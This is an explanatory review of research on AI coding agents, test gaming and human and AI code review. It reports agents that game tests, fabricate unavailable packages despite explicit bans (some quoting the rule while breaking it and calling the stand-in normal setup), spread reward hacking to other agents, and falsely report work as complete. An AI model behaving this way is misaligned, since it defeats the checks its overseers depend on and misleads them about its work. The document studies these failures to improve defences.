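*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report at Uppsala University, describes tasks that an agent had no honest way to pass. Matter built small projects that needed a package the agent couldn't get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The agent had to set up the project so that its tests would run, but the tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or changed the tests.

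An agent called SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5-Plus, fabricated the package in all 16 runs when no rule prohibited it. Matter then added an explicit rule to the agent's instructions that prohibited replacements and required the agent to report that the setup was impossible. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the same rule in the project's guide for contributors had little effect (the package was fabricated in 21 of 24 runs, compared with 24 of 24 with neutral text), and many agents never opened the file. In some runs the agent quoted the rule but still wrote the replacement, describing it as part of a normal setup.

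Matter next built a simpler agent to try combinations of measures. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent made the tests pass by illegitimate means:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against test gaming | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
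| The policy, the tool and a rule that names replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| A direct ban on replacements in the main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| The direct ban and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The ban worked far better when it named the exact behaviour. Qwen also needed a clear way to stop. With the direct ban alone, it fabricated the package in three runs and used up all its steps in the other 13. Both models set up a working control project every time, so none of the measures blocked legitimate work.

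Zero out of 16 is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate as high as 17%, and the runs covered only two impossible projects. The result also depended on the rest of the instructions. In Repo2Run, another setup agent, the same measures failed until Matter replaced a prompt that repeatedly reminded the agent to pass the tests.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied a related situation, in which the tests themselves were wrong. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose checks rejected valid answers or contained bad data. Some agents had a tool for reporting a broken test, some had a written policy that prohibited specific shortcuts, and some had both. Each figure covers 360 runs:

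| Measure | Runs with test gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| One sentence against gaming in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before. Of their 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the defect in the test.

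The 23.6% rate isn't typical of AI models, because Gomez left out six models that rarely gamed the tests in a first screening. The tool's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of its instructions, which told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming. Nine problems is also a small sample, especially when their baseline rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

The policy and tool that Matter borrowed from Gomez did much less against fabricated packages than against the shortcuts in Gomez's experiment, probably because the policy named those shortcuts but not fabricated packages. It mentioned only "mock or fake data", which an agent might not take to include packages. A team that writes such a policy should list the shortcuts it has seen and add new ones as they turn up.

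Human developers also write stand-ins for missing components, which is fine if they are clearly labelled. An unlabelled stand-in is easy to miss in review because it may look like any other new file in the diff. A reviewer can check whether any new file has the name of an external dependency. If the agent installed the stand-in only on its own machine, it won't appear in the diff, but rebuilding the project on a clean machine exposes the problem because the package is missing there.

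### Gaming that spreads between agents

Teams increasingly run several agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether test gaming spreads among such agents. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade gaming the test, so an honest agent could only accept the failure or report the test.

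Seven percent of the agents working alone gamed the test. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's gamed solution also gamed the test, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting gamed solutions did not reliably stop other agents from gaming the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 gamed solutions. The solutions stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there went on to game the test. These agents could still see a method that worked. Hiding rejected solutions from other agents would be sensible, though Vaid didn't test this.

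The behaviour also carried over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a gamed solution accepted went on to game a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new session after an incident is therefore an easy precaution.

Warnings from honest agents also reduced gaming. In networks of 256 agents, the share that gamed the first problem reached 12% after three further rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

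These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary projects, where honest code can usually pass the tests. Most of the experiments also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed greatly. Given the same accepted solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid compares the overall pattern to findings that people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval.

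### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

Even when an agent passes a good test suite without cheating, the tests don't cover much of what a maintainer cares about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which tests decide whether a patch counts as a solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of these patches and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They were not told who had written which.

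The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some patches were rejected for style or project conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the issue. So part of the gap comes from bugs that the tests missed. One disadvantage for the agents was that they had a single attempt, while human authors can usually revise after feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

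*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic solve rate for each model and a stricter one that also considers design and taste. Newer models still show a gap between the two.

| Model | Basic | With design and taste | Share of basic solutions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
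| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic measure but last on the stricter one. A team that chooses an agent by its test results may therefore leave its reviewers with more to correct.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. It comes from Cognition, which makes the agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would block a merge, and a solution with any such fault scores zero. A later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, also combines held-out tests with maintainers' criteria.

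One task was to write a new function that would print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the error output. A reviewer who knows why the maintainer wanted the function would catch this at once.

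In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 came second on the 50 hardest, with 6.3%.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different but equally valid solution. In METR's sample, the tests wrongly rejected a patch on only one of 27 issues. Still, code that fails a held-out test may be correct, so it is worth reading before rejecting it.

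### The tests that agents write

Agents write many of the tests that reviewers later rely on. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 agent pull requests with 3,122 human ones from AIDev, the dataset behind many of the pull-request studies. Tests were included in 42.9% of the agent requests and 40.0% of the human ones. In requests that included tests, they made up 40% of the changed lines for agents and 23% for humans.

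Agents tended to add tests rather than revise old ones. In a hand-read sample, 20.6% of the agent requests with tests modified existing tests alongside the program, compared with 43.5% of the human ones. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that agents rewrite tests to suit their code, but it could also mean that agents leave outdated tests in place.

Milanese and colleagues then counted test smells, which are patterns that make tests less useful or harder to maintain. The differences between agents and people were negligible in size. One smell is the "unknown" test, which usually contains no check. Agent requests added an average of 4.1 of these, against 1.9 for people, but only because a single agent request added 7,624. Without that request, the agents' average would be about 1.4.

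A low smell count doesn't show that tests would catch a bug. None of the ten smells in the study concerns mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a fake payment service that accepts every card. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that replaces too much mostly checks its own replacements. A reviewer can ask which parts of the real program would still run during the test. If almost none would, the test could pass with the program badly broken.

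FrontierCode checks agent-written tests more directly, by running them on the code from before the agent's change and requiring them to fail. A test that passes both before and after a bug fix can't have detected the bug. Careful developers have long done this check by hand, and a team can easily automate it.

### A weak test and two ways to expose it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the subscription that wrongly renews after 30 days instead of on the same day of the next month (or its last day, if that month is too short). The agent writes:

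```python
def next_renewal(start):
    year = start.year + start.month // 12
    month = start.month % 12 + 1
    return date(year, month, min(start.day, 28))
```

Every month has at least 28 days, so the function never produces an impossible date. But someone who pays on 31 March should next pay on 30 April, and the function gives 28 April. The agent's only test starts from 15 April and expects 15 May, so it passes. The test would also have passed on the old code, since 30 days after 15 April is 15 May, so FrontierCode's check would reject it.

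Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes small changes to the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

mutation score = (mutants caught ÷ mutants tried) × 100

| Mutant | Result for 15 April | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `% 12 + 1` becomes `% 12 + 2` | 15 June | Caught |
| `min` becomes `max` | 28 May | Caught |
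| `28` becomes `29` | 15 May | Survives |
| `start.year +` becomes `start.year -` | 15 May | Survives |

The score is 50%. The third mutant survives because no test would fail if the limit of 28 were wrong. To catch it, the developer needs a test with a start date after the 28th. They might choose 31 March and work out from the requirement that the answer should be 30 April. The new test fails on the agent's function, which exposes the bug.

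If the agent writes the new test by running its own function and copying the output, 28 April, as the expected answer, the test catches the mutant but treats the wrong date as correct. A test using 31 January would also raise the score without exposing the bug, because the function's answer for that date, 28 February, happens to be right.

A surviving mutant also doesn't always mean there is a bug. The fourth mutant survives because no test crosses the end of a year, but the function handles that case correctly. A perfect score doesn't prove that the function is right, either. The old function was wrong because it always added 30 days, but changing 30 to 29 or 31 makes the April test fail, so the test catches both mutants.

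Property-based testing would have found both versions of the bug. The developer states a rule that must hold for every input, instead of choosing examples, and a tool tries many inputs to find one that breaks it. Here the rule could be that the renewal has the same day number as the start date or falls on the last day of its month. The agent's function breaks this rule for 29 March because it returns 28 April, which is neither the 29th nor the last day of the month.

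Of the 365 possible start dates in 2026, 26 break the rule. If the tool tries 100 dates at random, the chance that it misses all 26 is less than one in 1,000 ((339 ÷ 365)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0006). One rule is seldom enough, though. A function that returned the start date unchanged would satisfy this one, so the developer should add a second rule that the renewal must fall in the following month.

### Which tests need another author

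Tests that existed before the agent started are still good evidence that a change hasn't broken old behaviour, as long as the agent hasn't altered them. Reviewers should read every edit to an existing test, even if they skim the rest of the test code. They should still ask for a test that fails before a fix and passes after it. They should also still run the tests on a clean machine, which matters more now because an agent may have fixed a gap in its setup on its own.

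The amount of test code is weaker evidence than it used to be that someone has thought about how a change might fail. Forty tests from a colleague suggested hours of such thought, but an agent can write 40 in minutes, all based on the same misreading of the task.

New behaviour needs some tests written independently of the agent. The simplest way to get them is for the developer to work out a handful of examples from the requirement before seeing any code, including awkward cases and combinations of features. A second model can suggest more, but it may make the same mistake about the requirement as the first. Some of the examples should stay hidden from the agent. Once the agent has seen a failing test and revised its code to pass, that example no longer works as a held-out test.

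Matter cites an experiment, ImpossibleBench, in which hiding the tests reduced gaming but also reduced the number of tasks agents completed legitimately, so hiding every test would be excessive. The experiment also supports letting agents report a problem or ask for help. On tasks in real code bases, GPT-5 gamed contradictory tests 66% of the time. The rate fell to 54% when it was told to stop and report such tests, and to 9% when it could also ask for human help.

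Human developers also write code to fit the tests. They fix the case that fails and move on, they choose examples they know their code can handle, and under pressure some change the test. Fagan's inspection teams included a separate tester decades before coding agents existed. None of these experiments gave human developers the same tasks under the same conditions, so they can't show that agents game tests more often than people do. However, an agent can overfit more thoroughly than most people would have the patience to, because it can revise its code against the same tests a hundred times in an afternoon.

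## Experiments on human and AI reviewers

Tests miss some bugs, so a team still depends on someone reading the change. To measure how many bugs a reviewer finds, researchers need code with known bugs. They can plant the bugs or use real ones that developers later found and fixed.

### How many planted problems people find

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Twenty-nine developers each reviewed up to three programs: one alone, one starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and one starting from a review that pointed out every planted problem.

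Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Most of these problems concerned maintainability, so the figure is not quite a bug detection rate. The programs were short, at 75 to 528 lines, and the developers could run them, so someone reviewing an unfamiliar change in a large project may well find a smaller share.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted problems, with the median again at 50%. ChatGPT had already listed 42% of them on average, so the developers added few. They kept 89% of its findings and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Their final reviews listed an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone, but the additional ones tended to be minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave ChatGPT's extra findings an average of 1.6 and the planted problems 2.2.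 One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

Developers who started from the complete review usually reported every planted problem, but they saved no time because they had to check each comment against the code. An AI review can therefore help reviewers find more bugs if it lists the right ones, but a mediocre review draws their attention away from the rest of the code. Today's models review far better than GPT-4 did, but people probably still search where a tool points them. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have finished their own, but did not test this.

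### AI labels and polished code

Experiments on AI labels have mostly measured reviewers' attention and opinions, not how many bugs they find. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for one 25-line function. Their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length whether or not it was labelled, which the researchers take to mean that they read labelled code no more thoroughly.

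That measure is indirect. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace may notice more the second time. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to record who found them.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. Labeling code as written with AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. However, they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a senior engineer. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code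 themselves, so the finding about AI labels may not hold where AI is less familiar. Some may also have overlooked the AI label, which was part of the message describing the change.

The finding about rank could matter when a senior developer submits an agent's change, because reviewers may credit the code with the developer's experience even though an agent wrote it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the study reports only the number of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments on buggy code, so partway through, the researchers required at least one comment.

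In a third experiment, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked participants to choose between two fixes for each of four security bugs (*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 2026). AI models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers said that one of the two came from a person. Participants switched in 17% of cases when told that their choice came from an AI model, and in 6% when told that it came from a person. The difference came entirely from students. The 14 professionals switched in two of 28 cases with each label, which is too little data to rule out a smaller bias.

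Participants said polish also affected their choices. Of the 93 in the analysis, 86% said readability had influenced them and 82% said code comments had. Professionals mentioned how easy a fix was to understand more often than how secure it was, perhaps because the researchers had told everyone that both fixes passed the tests. When participants described a conflict between clarity and security, they tended to choose security. Nobody in this experiment compared a polished wrong fix with a rough wrong fix, so it doesn't show whether polish hides bugs.

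### The experiment that is missing

There seems to be no good experiment on whether reviewers miss more bugs in agents' code than in people's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of reviewers' fatigue and over-reliance on AI as future work. METR's blind comparison of agent and human patches recorded whether maintainers would merge a patch, but not which known bugs they found.

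A study that could settle the question would first give agents and developers the same tasks and keep the mistakes each group made. Before the review, independent experts would identify the bugs using held-out tests and pair each agent bug with a human bug of the same type and severity, in a change of similar size. Without this matching, one group's bugs might be easier to find.

Professional reviewers who know the project would each review changes from both groups in a fixed time. The researchers would randomly vary how the author was labeled and whether reviewers saw the author's own description and tests or a neutral summary. If reviewers found more bugs with the neutral summary, that would be direct evidence that polished descriptions and tests hide bugs. The study would also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer could catch every bug by objecting to everything.

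Such a study is feasible. Suppose reviewers really find 50% of the bugs in human code and 40% of those in agent code. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the study needs about 385 attempts to find a bug in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

If each reviewer sees four bugs from each group, about 100 reviewers are needed, and somewhat more because results from the same person tend to be similar. Butler and colleagues recruited more than four times as many.

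### What AI reviewers catch in real pull requests

There is much more data on AI reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on real bugs with a benchmark called CRBugBench. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private code bases at one large company.

Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source tasks, and people found it only after the merge in the rest. For the bugs found later, the researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix back to the pull request that had introduced the bug, then used an AI model to remove doubtful matches. They checked 40 of the benchmark's bugs by hand and found that 37 were genuine and detectable from the available information.

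The AI reviewer received the project's code, the change, and the pull request's title and description, with no hint that there was a bug. It ranked its comments by severity, and a panel of three AI models judged whether any of the top five identified the known bug.

| Share of bugs in the top five comments | Found by people before merge | Found after merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
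| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The rise from 47.7% to 71.9% happened between February and July 2026. An Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average.

Much of this improvement came from longer lists of comments. Opus 4.6 made about two comments per review and Opus 5 about six. If only the first comment counts, the average rose from 36% to 42%. A longer list is still useful if the comments are right, but CRBugBench checks for only one known bug per task, so it doesn't measure whether the other comments identify real bugs or are false alarms.

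The AI reviewers did worse on the private code than on the open-source code, with scores up to 25.5% lower. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap in scores. Private projects may require more specialist knowledge. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including later bug fixes, during training, in which case the open-source scores are too high. The lower scores are the better guide for a company deciding whether to trust an AI reviewer with its own code.

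Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The 50% doesn't measure how well people review, because the benchmark was built so that half its bugs were ones people had caught and half were ones they had missed. The agent caught 64.2% of the bugs people had missed, which adds 32.1 points to the 50% and gives the combined figure. The comparison also leaves out every bug that nobody has found yet.

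### Which bugs AI reviewers miss, and why

When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. In runs by leading models, the agent opened that file 95.6% of the time and commented on it 80.2% of the time, but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time.

Yang and colleagues estimated how each characteristic of a change affected the odds of catching a bug, holding the others constant. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff, and nearly twice as high if it was severe. They were lower in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. The odds were about half as high in pull requests that fixed another bug as in those that added a feature. The researchers suspect that the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break.

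Some agents believed what the author had written. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description both said what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. This weakness is worrying when the author is also an agent, because agents have falsely reported that their work was complete. A reviewer needs to know what the code should do, but the author's claim that it does so isn't evidence.

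Running the code is one way to check such claims, but agents did this in only 8% of their steps. When Opus 5 ran the code, it found bugs that the other models had missed. In one case it downloaded about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them, and showed that it worked for only two of nine.

Patches that already pass the tests are even harder to review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 agent patches for the web framework Django that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. More effort helped, but even the best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

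Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. The stricter tests reject about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests. If teams received wrong patches at that rate, an average reviewer of this kind would reduce the share of wrong patches from 17% before review to about 11% of those accepted. The true benefit may be larger, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool with such a review step, though the results are not very favorable to it.

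A stricter reviewer can also reject more correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 short buggy programs, but it also rejected 18.2% of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 sessions, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that more detailed instructions can make a model more likely to find fault with correct code. False alarms waste reviewers' time and lead them to ignore the tool.

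### The bugs agents report and the bugs maintainers fix

An AI reviewer can also be right about most of its findings and still miss what matters to users. In *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues had agents search 20 whole projects for bugs, using the code as it stood on 1 January 2025. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs already in that code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

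The best of the ten models found 20.8% of those bugs. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. Yet a panel of AI judges considered about 85% of a sample of findings valid, and a human grader agreed with 93% of the panel's clear verdicts. Most of the findings were therefore real bugs, but different from the ones maintainers had fixed.

| Share of all bugs in the group | Agents' findings | Maintainers' fixes |
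|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unhandled extreme value, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| No code for a type of input that the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Agents tended to find mistakes in existing code, while maintainers more often fixed omissions. The bugs maintainers fixed were also more likely to appear only in a particular environment (10.8%, compared with 4.7% for agents) or to require someone to look at the output (3.8%, compared with 0.7%). Overlapping chart labels, for example, are obvious on screen but hard to spot in the code.

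The comparison doesn't show that maintainers couldn't find the agents' bugs. They may have known about some and decided not to fix them, and users may never trigger others. The list of fixed bugs is also imperfect, since a hand check rejected 12 of 100. Searching a whole project is also a different task from reviewing one change. Still, the results suggest that many valid AI comments don't guarantee that a change will work for its users.

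### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

If one reviewer isn't enough, a team can add a second, though correlated errors reduce the benefit. The share of bugs that get past both is:

bugs left = share the first reviewer misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of bugs. Independent reviewers would leave 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but that figure changes with the overlap in what they miss:

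| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bugs left |
|---|---|
| 0% (they never miss the same bug) | 0% |
| 30% (independent) | 9% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 100% (they miss exactly the same bugs) | 30% |

Reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same bugs, because some bugs are harder to catch than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 95% of the easy bugs and 45% of the hard ones, and half of all bugs are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer then catches 70% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each half, two reviewers together would miss 15% of all bugs ((0.05² + 0.55²) ÷ 2). A third such reviewer would reduce this to 8%, compared with 3% if their mistakes were independent across all bugs.

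Human programmers' errors overlap too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

In PROBE, different AI models found largely the same bugs. Paina and colleagues sorted the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found them. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that no run had found. If the models had found bugs at random within each bug type, these figures would have been between 12% and 17%. A different model is therefore likely to find much the same bugs, although the results don't show whether models share blind spots or the missed bugs are hard for everyone.

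Teams often hope to avoid the problem by having a different company's model do the second review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using a different model. Some of the data are also questionable because the records of the same-model reviews didn't include the model's original output.

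In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the reviewer's strength mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a reviewer read each solution without running it and returned a final version.

| Share of final solutions that were correct | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed | GPT-5.5 reviewed |
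|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 wrote | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 wrote | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's wrong solutions and broke 13 that had been correct. The best mixed pair did no better than Claude writing alone. A reviewer that only comments would do less harm, since the author could reject bad suggestions, but this wouldn't help if the author were an agent that accepts every comment.

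CRBugBench doesn't clearly support mixing models either. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average detection rate by 3.5 percentage points, while combining reviews from three different models raised it by 2.5. Both cost more than three times as much as a single review. A second model is worth adding if it reviews well, but its errors aren't independent just because another company made it.

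### Reviewers against executable specifications

Two AI reviewers can also miss the same bug because neither knows what the code should do. An executable specification gives them this information as an example that a tool can run. For the monthly subscription, the example might be "Given a customer who joined on 31 January 2026, when the subscription first renews, then the payment is due on 28 February."

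Zietsman (2026) ran three experiments in March comparing AI reviewers with such specifications. Each experiment used only five short Python functions with one planted bug each, so a single function accounts for 20% of the result. Zietsman wrote the specifications to target the planted bugs, which guaranteed them a perfect score. That score therefore doesn't show how many bugs ordinary specifications would catch, and the reviewers' failures are more informative.

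In the first two experiments, Claude reviewed code written by Claude. It found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. The second set of bugs broke conventions of a particular field that the functions' descriptions didn't mention. Claude found three of these bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of the five. It never found the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates with a formula that looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that bond markets use a different one.

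The third experiment used reviewers from several companies and five more bugs of this kind. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundaries of the natural-gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
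| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex each found the same three of the five bugs, so using both caught no more than using Claude alone. Adding Gemini would have caught one more. In the fuel example, the code had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule. A developer without aviation knowledge would have found that very convincing.

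These experiments tested too few functions to show whether mixed-family review is generally better or worse than same-family review. Amazon Q did worse than Claude even though it ran a Claude model. Small hints also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five runs with the original file, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line at the top.

The experiments show that reviewers from several companies can all miss a bug because they lack one fact, and that a single example containing that fact exposes the bug. Someone still has to know the fact and write the example correctly. If the specification for fuel reserves swapped the same two numbers as the faulty code, the code would pass.

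### Where a person still adds something

The best argument for AI review is that Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs in CRBugBench that people had found only after the merge. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, and in many cases so had the project's tests. An AI reviewer can check the fortieth change of the day as carefully as the first, for about $3 per change, and successive models have improved quickly. A team without time for people to review every change carefully would probably catch more bugs with a good AI reviewer than with a hurried colleague.

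However, Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. If it had replaced those reviewers, the bugs would have reached the product unless something else had caught them. It would probably miss more on private code. When an agent also wrote the change, the AI reviewer may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task or believe its description of the change, in which case the review adds little.

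Yang and colleagues found that people did relatively better on maintainability, and agents on severe bugs and reliability. The result for severe bugs is weaker than it looks, because a bug that human reviewers missed entered the benchmark only if someone later reported and fixed it, which is more likely when the bug is severe. The bugs that people missed would therefore look more serious than those they caught, even if severity didn't affect their reviewing.

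An AI reviewer is well placed to notice a mistake that the code itself shows, such as a reversed comparison, an unhandled empty list or a 30-day month in a function called `next_month`. It is much less likely to notice a violation of an unwritten rule, a fault that appears only on a customer's machine, or a page that looks wrong on screen.

The subscription illustrates this too. A customer who joined on 31 January pays on 28 February. The next payment is due on 28 March if the code counts from the last payment, or 31 March if it counts from the joining date. Both versions are reasonable code, and only the company's terms determine which is wrong. A colleague who has dealt with billing complaints may spot the problem at once, but one from another team is no better placed than the AI reviewer. Once someone adds the rule to the requirements, that colleague and the AI can both check the code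 against it.

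## Studies of pairing with a person or an agent

Code review usually starts after the author has finished, when a misunderstanding may already affect the whole change. In pair programming, two developers work together at one computer from the start. The driver types while the navigator watches, asks questions and thinks ahead, and they swap roles from time to time.

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of experiments that compared pairs with developers working alone. On average, pairs wrote slightly better code and finished sooner, but used more working time in total. For example, if one developer needs 10 hours for a feature and a pair needs 7, the pair finishes three hours earlier but uses 14 hours of working time. Pairs finished simple tasks faster but with worse code, and wrote better code on complex tasks but with much more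 effort. The results varied widely between experiments, and there were signs that studies favourable to pairing were more likely to be published.

Pairing also seems to help people learn. *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses* (2017), which covers 3,308 students, found benefits for assignments, exams and passing rates, but not for students' feelings about the work.

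### What an agent can replace

A human partner catches slips as they happen, challenges the design, and shares knowledge. Afterward, two people understand the code. An agent can fill some of these roles better than others.

**Catching slips.** When a developer pairs with an agent, the agent usually writes the code throughout while the developer watches. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. For 23% of prompts, watching live was their only check.

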